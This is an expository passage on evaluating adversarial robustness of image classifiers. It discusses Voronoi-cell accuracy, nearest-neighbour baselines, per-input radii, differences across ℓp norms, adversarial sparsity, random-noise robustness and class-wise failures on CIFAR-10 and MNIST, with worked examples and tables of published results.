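In a set of 10,000 images, a cell has up to 9,999 neighbours to check, but most are irrelevant at moderate radii because, by the argument above, a data point more than 2ε from x cannot cut into the ball. For larger radii, an earlier version of the paper by Kim and colleagues gives bounds that use only the m nearest neighbours. Ignoring the other neighbours makes the region too large, which gives a lower bound on the accuracy. Also shrinking the ball's radius to just under half the distance from x to the first ignored neighbour gives an upper bound, because the region is then too small. Both bounds assume a perfect attack on each region.

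In ℓ2, each neighbour restricts the adversary to a half-space, so the cell is convex and projected gradient descent works well. Kim and Malde project onto the ball first and then onto the cell. The second step cannot move the point out of the ball, because x is in the cell and projecting onto a convex set never increases the distance to a point in that set.

The preprint describes the cells as convex without restricting the norm, but in ℓ∞ they need not be. Suppose the data points are (0, 0) and (2, 1). In ℓ∞, the points (0.9, 0.5) and (1.4, −0.5) are both closer to (0, 0), but their midpoint, (1.15, 0), is closer to (2, 1). An attack in ℓ∞, the most common norm in this field, therefore needs a more careful search. Ties can also fill whole areas in ℓ∞. If the data points are (0, 0) and (2, 0), every point (x, 5) with x between 0 and 2 is at distance 5 from both, so neither input's test covers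 it.

### Is the nearest neighbour a good standard?

Both remedies reward agreement with a nearest-neighbour classifier, so they are only as reliable as that classifier. Kim and Malde measured its accuracy on training images by leaving out one image at a time and giving it the class of the nearest remaining image. With ℓ2 distance, this class was correct for 97% of MNIST digits but only 35% of CIFAR-10 images.

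The second figure is a serious problem for a_Vor. About 65% of CIFAR-10 training images, when removed from the training set, lie in the cell of an image from another class. In these cases, once ε reaches the distance between the two images, a_Vor penalises a classifier for labelling the removed image correctly, even though that image is a real photograph.

Well-separated classes do not prevent this. CIFAR-10 images of different classes are at least 0.212 apart in ℓ∞, but an image's own class may be farther away still. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) calls this misalignment and treats it as a separate property from separation. Kim and Malde's own figures show it too. For each training image they computed

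−log₂(distance to nearest other class / (distance to nearest same class + distance to nearest other class)),

which is exactly 1 when the two distances are equal and lower when the image's own class is closer. The average in ℓ2 was 0.76 for MNIST and 1.007 for CIFAR-10. For a typical CIFAR-10 image, then, the nearest image of its own class is no closer than the nearest image of any other class.

Kim and Malde reply that the problem is the distance measure, and that a better one would make the nearest neighbour more accurate. Their definitions allow any distance, including one learned by a network. But if the nearest neighbour under some distance were always right, it would already be a perfect classifier. Similarly, Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with human judgement if every input is closer to all members of its own class than to any member of another, and prove that constructing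 such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task. An imperfect learned distance may still improve on ℓ2, but the robustness score would then depend on the network that supplied it. Kim and colleagues present independence from such a reference model as an advantage of their method.

The measure a_Vor also applies only to a fixed set of data points. Unlike with a_max, adding an image to the test set can change whether another image passes, because the new image takes over part of its neighbours' cells. Evaluations on two different samples of 1,000 images therefore differ in the test applied as well as in the images. The theorem that the nearest-neighbour classifier is best also holds only for the images that define the cells, and Kim and colleagues state that it does not cover generalisation to new images.

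#### How robust the nearest neighbour is on new images

Hagai and Weiss (2024), in *On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier*, tested the nearest-neighbour classifier on images outside its training set. They prove that if the nearest training image of the right class is closer by δ than any of the wrong class, no ℓ2 perturbation smaller than δ/2 can change the prediction. They made two-class problems from every pair of classes in three data sets, 135 in all, and compared the classifier with TRADES. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on the 45 CIFAR-10 pairs, with TRADES settings chosen separately for each pair.

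| | Nearest neighbour | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| Clean test images | 75.1 | 92.7 |
| Test images, ℓ∞ radius 8/255 | 58.8 | 73.4 |
| Test images, ℓ2 radius 1.74 | 53.0 | 27.9 |
| Training images, ℓ∞ radius 8/255 | 100 | 74.6 |
| Training images, ℓ2 radius 1.74 | 100 | 29.3 |

TRADES was trained against ℓ∞ attacks and does best on test images in that norm, but it does far worse at the ℓ2 radius. Hagai and Weiss conclude that adversarially trained models are still less robust than the nearest neighbour.

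The results on test images support that conclusion less strongly than they appear to. The nearest neighbour's 53.0% is barely above the 50% that a constant answer would score with two equally common classes. The theorem predicts the 100% on training images for well-separated classes, but this result is little evidence of how the method performs on new images. Hagai and Weiss do not recommend the method on raw pixels, and suggest using nearest neighbours in another feature space.

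The link with the nearest neighbour also applies to ordinary curves, because a_Vor equals a_max at small radii. Kim and colleagues point out that many defences therefore inadvertently train networks to agree with a nearest-neighbour classifier close to the data. That does no harm where the true class is constant, but the same rule is a poor guide farther out, as the 35% shows.

### A different radius for each input

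Some images lie much closer to another class than other images do. Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits were easier to turn into each other, and warned that one radius may not suit a whole data set. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (Chowdhury and Urner, 2021) proposes adapting the radius to each input. Chowdhury and Urner measure the distance ρ from an input to the nearest data point with a different label, and require the classifier to be right throughout a ball of radius c × ρ. If c is at most 1/2, balls of different classes never overlap, because each radius is at most half the distance between the two centres.

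Their example has four points in the plane. The points (−1, 0.9) and (1, 0.9) belong to one class, and (−1, 1.1) and (1, 2) to the other. The two on the left are only 0.2 apart, so a single radius for all four can be at most 0.1. A horizontal boundary at height 1 classifies all four correctly at that radius, although it is only 0.1 from (1, 0.9) and 1 from (1, 2). With c = 1/2, the radius stays at 0.1 for the two points on the left but grows to 0.55 for the two on the right. The horizontal boundary now fails at (1, 0.9), but a boundary that slopes upwards to the right can pass on all four.

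Plotting accuracy against c instead of ε would give a curve that never rises and is unaffected by overlapping balls for c up to 1/2. For the horizontal boundary, accuracy would stay at 1 until c is about 0.09 and then fall to 3/4. Unlike a_Vor, this measure does not depend on neighbours from the same class, and it tests only a ball around each input, not the far corners of a cell.

Chowdhury and Urner also use the balls for training, by adding random points from each ball and giving them the label of its centre. They prove that a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on the enlarged data still approaches zero error as the sample grows, if each input has only one possible label. The guarantee requires a sample size that grows faster than exponentially with the number of dimensions, so it is of no practical use for images.

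The adapted radii still depend on distances within the data set. For CIFAR-10 in ℓ∞, c = 1/2 gives every training image a radius of at least 27/255, which is more than the 25/255 at which changes fooled human labellers. Lowering the closest pair's radius to the usual 8/255 requires a c of about 0.15.

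## What one curve leaves out: other norms, the number of failures and which inputs fail

Even at radii too small to change any input's true class, an accuracy curve leaves out a good deal. It covers only one norm, counts an input as a failure whether one perturbation fools the model or most do, and gives the share of inputs that fail but not which ones.

### Other norms

For a linear classifier with two classes, the curves in different norms have the same shape. Such a classifier computes w · x + b, where w is a list of weights and b is a constant, and chooses the class by the sign of the result. Göpfert and colleagues show that the distance from x to the decision boundary is |w · x + b| divided by

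- ‖w‖₁ in the ℓ∞ norm,
- ‖w‖₂ in the ℓ2 norm,
- ‖w‖∞ in the ℓ1 norm.

The divisor is the same for every input, so changing the norm multiplies all the distances by one factor, which stretches or squeezes the curve horizontally. Risse and colleagues extend the result to every ℓp norm with p of at least 1. For example, the accuracy of the four-pixel classifier that only sums the pixels drops from 100% to 0% at a radius of 0.05 in ℓ∞, 0.1 in ℓ2 and 0.2 in ℓ1.

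The factor depends on the classifier, so the curves of two linear classifiers can cross in one norm and not in another. Risse and colleagues give an example, and a smaller one is easy to check by hand. One class contains the points (1, 1) and (3, −1), and the other contains their negatives, (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). Classifier A uses the sign of x₁, and classifier B uses the sign of x₁ + x₂. Both classify all four points correctly.

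| | Distances in ℓ2 | Distances in ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 3, 3 | 1, 1, 3, 3 |
| B | 1.41 for all four | 1 for all four |

In ℓ2, B is more accurate than A at radii between 1 and 1.41, and A is more accurate between 1.41 and 3. In ℓ∞, B is never more accurate than A.

With a curved boundary, the shapes of the accuracy curves can differ too, because the factor depends on the boundary's direction near each input. Göpfert and colleagues use the parabola x₂ = x₁² as a boundary and place points around it, all at ℓ2 distance 1. Accuracy in ℓ2 drops to zero in one jump, while in ℓ1 and ℓ∞ it falls in several steps. For another set of points around the same parabola, the three curves are almost identical.

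A perturbation's ℓ∞ norm is never larger than its ℓ2 norm, so at the same numerical radius the ℓ∞ ball contains the ℓ2 ball. Göpfert and colleagues conclude that showing robustness in ℓ∞ is enough to show it in the other norms. This is correct for any classifier but seldom useful for images. Guaranteeing a CIFAR-10 accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 this way would require the same accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5, where the adversary can turn every image grey. The ℓ2 accuracy at 0.5 also has an upper bound, which is the ℓ∞ accuracy at a radius of 0.5/√3072, or about 2.3/255. These two bounds are so far apart that each norm needs its own measurement.

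#### Rankings across four norms

Scionis and colleagues made those measurements for 20 CIFAR-10 networks and ranked them in each norm by the Defense Optimality Index, which orders classifiers by the area under their curves. The table gives the ranks of six of the networks.

| Network | Norm used in training | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C6 | ℓ∞ | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |
| C10 | ℓ∞ | 19 | 16 | 13 | 9 |
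| C11 | ℓ2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| C8 | ℓ1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| C16 | ℓ0 | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| C9 | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 |

C6 ranks first in ℓ∞ and in the bottom half everywhere else. C10 and C11 have the same network design and come from the same earlier work, but they were trained with different norms and rank very differently.

Much of the pattern follows from the training norm. The top eleven networks in ℓ∞ were all trained against ℓ∞ perturbations. The top five in ℓ2 are C8 and the four networks trained against ℓ2 perturbations. Twelve of the 20 networks had ℓ∞ training, so a low rank in ℓ∞ often means only that a network was trained some other way.

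C6 keeps 66.7% accuracy at the usual ℓ∞ radius and 62.7% at the usual ℓ2 radius, but only 7.8% at an ℓ1 radius of 12. C8 keeps 35.7%, 62.2% and 51.7% at the same radii. If the adversary may use any of the three norms at these radii, C6's accuracy is at most 7.8%, which its ℓ∞ curve does not show.

The ImageNet rankings vary less across norms. I4, I9 and I10 are among the top four of the ten networks in every norm. All ten had ℓ∞ training, which probably explains some of the agreement.

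### How many perturbations work

Olivier and Raj imagine a defence that removes 99% of the working perturbations around every input. Its adversarial accuracy is still 0%, the same as with no defence. They propose adversarial sparsity to measure this kind of partial protection. For ℓ2 perturbations, the calculation for one input goes as follows:

1. Choose a random direction u.
2. Find the smallest angle α for which some perturbation of norm exactly ε, at an angle of at most α to u, fools the classifier.
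3. Repeat for 100 random directions and average the angles.

A larger average means working perturbations are harder to find. Step 2 is a binary search on the angle α. At each stage, projected gradient descent searches for an error in the part of the sphere within α of u.

The ℓ∞ version starts from a random corner of the cube and puts the input's entries in a random order. Sparsity is the number of entries, taken in that order, that the adversary must be allowed to change before it finds an error. Olivier and Raj compute both versions only for inputs on which an unrestricted attack succeeds.

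For a ResNet-18, a common image network, with ordinary training on CIFAR-10, ℓ2 sparsity at ε = 0.5 is 0.180 radians, which means an adversary starting from a random direction has to turn by only about 10° to find an error. Adversarial training raises the angle to 0.553 radians, or about 32°.

How much sparsity adds to the minimum adversarial distance r depends on the shape of the error region. In 3,072 dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given direction, so if the boundary is flat, the angle is close to arcsin(r/ε) and sparsity contains the same information as r. For example, an angle of 10° at ε = 0.5 corresponds to a distance of about 0.09. Sparsity adds information when the errors form a narrow pocket, which can be close to the input and still hard to reach from most directions.

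The flat case also fits what Olivier and Raj saw at large radii. Accuracy soon reached zero, but sparsity declined slowly, as r/ε does. At radii where both the ordinary and the adversarially trained network had almost no accuracy, sparsity was more than five times higher for the adversarially trained one.

However, sparsity does not count the perturbations that work. Olivier and Raj prove that for ℓ∞, when the failing corners are scattered at random, sparsity grows roughly as n − log₂ k, where n is the number of input values and k is the number of failing corners. Each extra unit of sparsity then means about half as many failures. This relationship does not hold when errors are clustered. Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier fails at every corner where one particular pixel value rises, which is half of all corners. Half the random starting corners already fail, so their sparsity is 0. From the others,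 the adversary reaches that pixel value in the random order after about 1,536 entries on average. The mean over all starting corners is about 768, far above the 277 of the adversarially trained ResNet-18 in the table below.

#### Results for defended networks

The table gives some of Olivier and Raj's results on CIFAR-10, at radius 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. The first five rows are versions of a ResNet-18 without adversarial training. The last two use a separate network for each norm.

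| Defence or training | Adversarial accuracy, ℓ∞ | Sparsity, ℓ∞ | Sparsity, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 56.8 | 0.180 |
| JPEG compression of the input | 0% | 80.9 | 0.161 |
| Fewer colour levels | 0% | 60.1 | 0.178 |
| Spatial smoothing | 0% | 77.7 | 0.147 |
| Training on images patched together from several others | 0% | 105 | 0.272 |
| Adversarial training, ResNet-18 | 47.2% | 277 | 0.553 |
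| Adversarial training, much larger network | 65.8% | 202 | 0.545 |

Researchers regard the three preprocessing defences in rows two to four as broken because strong attacks defeat them on every input. Judged by sparsity, JPEG compression and smoothing seem to give some protection in ℓ∞ but not in ℓ2. Both also lower clean accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Training on patched images raises sparsity in both norms without adversarial training, but this improvement is not visible in the accuracy, which is 0%.

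The larger network in the last row has higher accuracy than the ResNet-18 above it but lower sparsity. Olivier and Raj suggest that better training first protects inputs on which few perturbations worked. Those inputs then drop out of the average, and the remaining ones have lower sparsity. A fair comparison of two networks would use only inputs that both get wrong under attack.

#### A peak at the training radius

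For a ResNet-18 adversarially trained at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, sparsity falls overall as ε grows but has a small peak at 0.5, where one would expect it to keep falling. The network therefore looks slightly more vulnerable on a sphere of radius just below 0.5 than on the sphere of radius 0.5. Olivier and Raj interpret this to mean that, for some inputs, adversarial training removes errors from the sphere of radius 0.5 but not from inside it. They report very similar behaviour in ℓ∞.

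The averaging could also contribute to the peak. As the radius grows, more inputs become breakable, and the newly breakable ones tend to have few working perturbations, which raises the average sparsity. The peak also does not show that the exact-norm accuracy curve rises, because an input can have higher sparsity at 0.5 and still fail there. Networks with catastrophic overfitting show the same weakness to shorter steps, but much more strongly.

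### Random perturbations

A more direct way to count failures is to draw perturbations at random. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines probabilistic robustness as the probability that the classifier is still right after a random perturbation. This probability can be very high even where adversarial accuracy is zero.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, measured the difference. They trained a separate network for each pair of CIFAR-10 classes. For each test image, they computed the gradient once and looked for the shortest step in that direction that changed the classification. They found such a step for about 90% of correctly classified images. The average ℓ2 norm of these steps was between 0.35 and 1.47, depending on the pair of classes. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations on each of these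 images, drawn from a ball with a radius several times the length of the successful step. The table gives the share of images for which at least one random perturbation changed the classification, as a median over pairs of classes.

| Radius of the ball | Images broken by random noise |
|---|---|
| 2 times the adversarial norm | 0.17% |
| 5 times | 2.57% |
| 10 times | 40.57% |

For two ImageNet networks, the figures at ten times the adversarial norm were only 2.5% and 1.4%.

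Most of this comes from the number of dimensions. Sutton and colleagues prove that if a flat boundary lies at distance r from the input, a random point in the ball of radius δ lands beyond it with probability at most

½ × (1 − r²/δ²)^(d/2),

where d is the number of input values. For a CIFAR-10 image and a ball five times as large as r, that is about 3 in 10²⁸.

At ten times the distance, the bound is about one in ten million, so 2,000 samples should almost never include a failure. Yet 40.57% of images failed. The boundaries may not be flat, but another likely reason is that the attack overestimated the minimum distances, because a single gradient direction rarely leads to the nearest error. If a flat boundary were at six-tenths of the reported distance, 2,000 samples would include about one failure on average.

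Fawzi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for noise drawn exactly on the sphere. A random perturbation of norm η moves the input towards a given flat boundary by only about η/√d. They prove that linear classifiers can therefore withstand random noise larger than the smallest adversarial perturbation by a factor proportional to √d. They tested a linear classifier that told 4s from 5s in MNIST, with every image scaled to an ℓ2 norm of 1. Adversarial perturbations with an average norm of 0.08 changed its answer, while random noise could reach a norm of 0.97 before more than 1% of the draws did.

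#### Why the ball and the sphere hardly differ for noise

Fawzi and colleagues drew noise on the sphere, and Sutton and colleagues drew it from the ball. The choice makes almost no difference in high dimensions, because nearly all of a ball's volume is close to its surface. The volume of a ball grows as its radius to the power d, so the share of a ball of radius ε that lies within tε of the centre is tᵈ. In two dimensions, a quarter of the area lies within half the radius. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, the share within 0.99ε is 0.99³⁰⁷², or about 4 in 10¹⁴, and about 95% of random points lie in the outermost thousandth of the radius.

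The calculation holds in any norm, but it assumes that the points are spread evenly over the ball. If an evaluator instead draws a norm at random between 0 and ε and then a direction, half the points have a norm below ε/2.

This does not make the two constraints equivalent for an adversary, who can choose a point near the centre no matter how little of the volume is there. The reasons to expect a_max and a_exact to agree come from the shape of error regions, not from volume.

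#### Noise as a test and as training

Sutton and colleagues argue that, because failures are so rare, random noise is a poor way to detect or defend against adversarial examples, and methods based on it would need exponentially many samples. This is a good argument against searching for errors with noise, but it does not undermine randomized smoothing, which only has to estimate how often the most common answer occurs and does not need to find rare failures.

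Robustness to noise also does not imply adversarial robustness. Zhang and colleagues compared 13 training methods on 229 networks and found that adversarial training usually improves both kinds of robustness. Methods designed for random perturbations keep clean accuracy higher but provide less adversarial robustness. Sutton and colleagues also found that training with noise did little against adversarial perturbations, but in their tests it greatly lowered clean accuracy. They used noise of up to the full pixel range, which may explain the difference.

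### Which inputs fail

Two classifiers can have exactly the same curve and fail on different inputs. Take four images, two of cats and two of ships, with these minimum adversarial distances:

| Image | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| First cat | 1 | 4 |
| Second cat | 2 | 3 |
| First ship | 3 | 2 |
| Second ship | 4 | 1 |

Both sets of distances are 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the two maximum-norm curves are identical, as is any score computed from them. At ε = 2.5 both classifiers have an accuracy of 50%, but attacks succeed on every cat for A and on every ship for B. If the application depends on recognising ships, A is the better choice.

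Adversarial accuracy differs greatly between classes in real networks. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) reports that an adversarially trained ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 had an accuracy of 71.9% on ships and 21.2% on cats under ten steps of projected gradient descent in ℓ∞. The training set has the same number of images of each class.

In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) scored the robustness of 17 CIFAR-10 networks on each class. "Cat" scored lowest in 13 networks, and "automobile" scored highest in ten. The paper suggests that the weakness on cats comes from the data rather than the training. Results from Sutton and colleagues' two-class networks, which had no adversarial training, support this. Cats and dogs needed the smallest adversarial perturbations of all 45 pairs of classes, with an average ℓ2 norm of 0.35 on test images.

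Shah and colleagues also report that more robust networks tend to have a larger gap between their best and worst classes. That result is less certain, because their score for an image is

√(π/2) × (probability of the true class − highest other probability),

or zero if the difference is negative. They describe it as a certified lower bound on the ℓ2 distance to an error. But, as with adversarial hypervolume, rescaling a network's outputs can raise the score without moving the decision boundary, so it cannot be a lower bound for the network itself. The gap is also a plain difference between two class averages. If every class's score doubles, the gap doubles too, even though the classes are no less equal in proportion.

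Individual inputs vary more than classes do. Across 100 inputs to the ordinary ResNet-18, Olivier and Raj found that ℓ2 sparsity had a standard deviation of 0.144, almost as large as the network's average of 0.180. An adversarially trained network was also more likely to get inputs right that had high sparsity on the ordinary network. Some inputs therefore seem easier to protect than others, whatever the training.

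#### What per-input distances add

A minimum-norm attack already produces a distance for every input, so publishing the list takes no extra computation. If the list also includes each input's true class, readers can draw a separate curve for each class. These curves are less precise than the overall one. A test set of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images has only about 100 per class, so at 50% accuracy the 95% margin of sampling error for a single class is about 10 percentage points.

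The list also shows how often two classifiers fail on the same inputs. For an exact-norm curve, the list has to record whether each input passed at each radius.

With each input's distances in several norms, one can also calculate accuracy against an adversary who may use any of those norms. An input counts as correct only if its distance in every norm is above that norm's limit. C9, the network trained against three norms, has accuracies of 40.3% in ℓ1, 58.9% in ℓ2 and 36.0% in ℓ∞ at the usual radii. If all three tests used the same images, its combined accuracy could be from 0% to 36.0%, depending on how many images it classifies correctly in all three.
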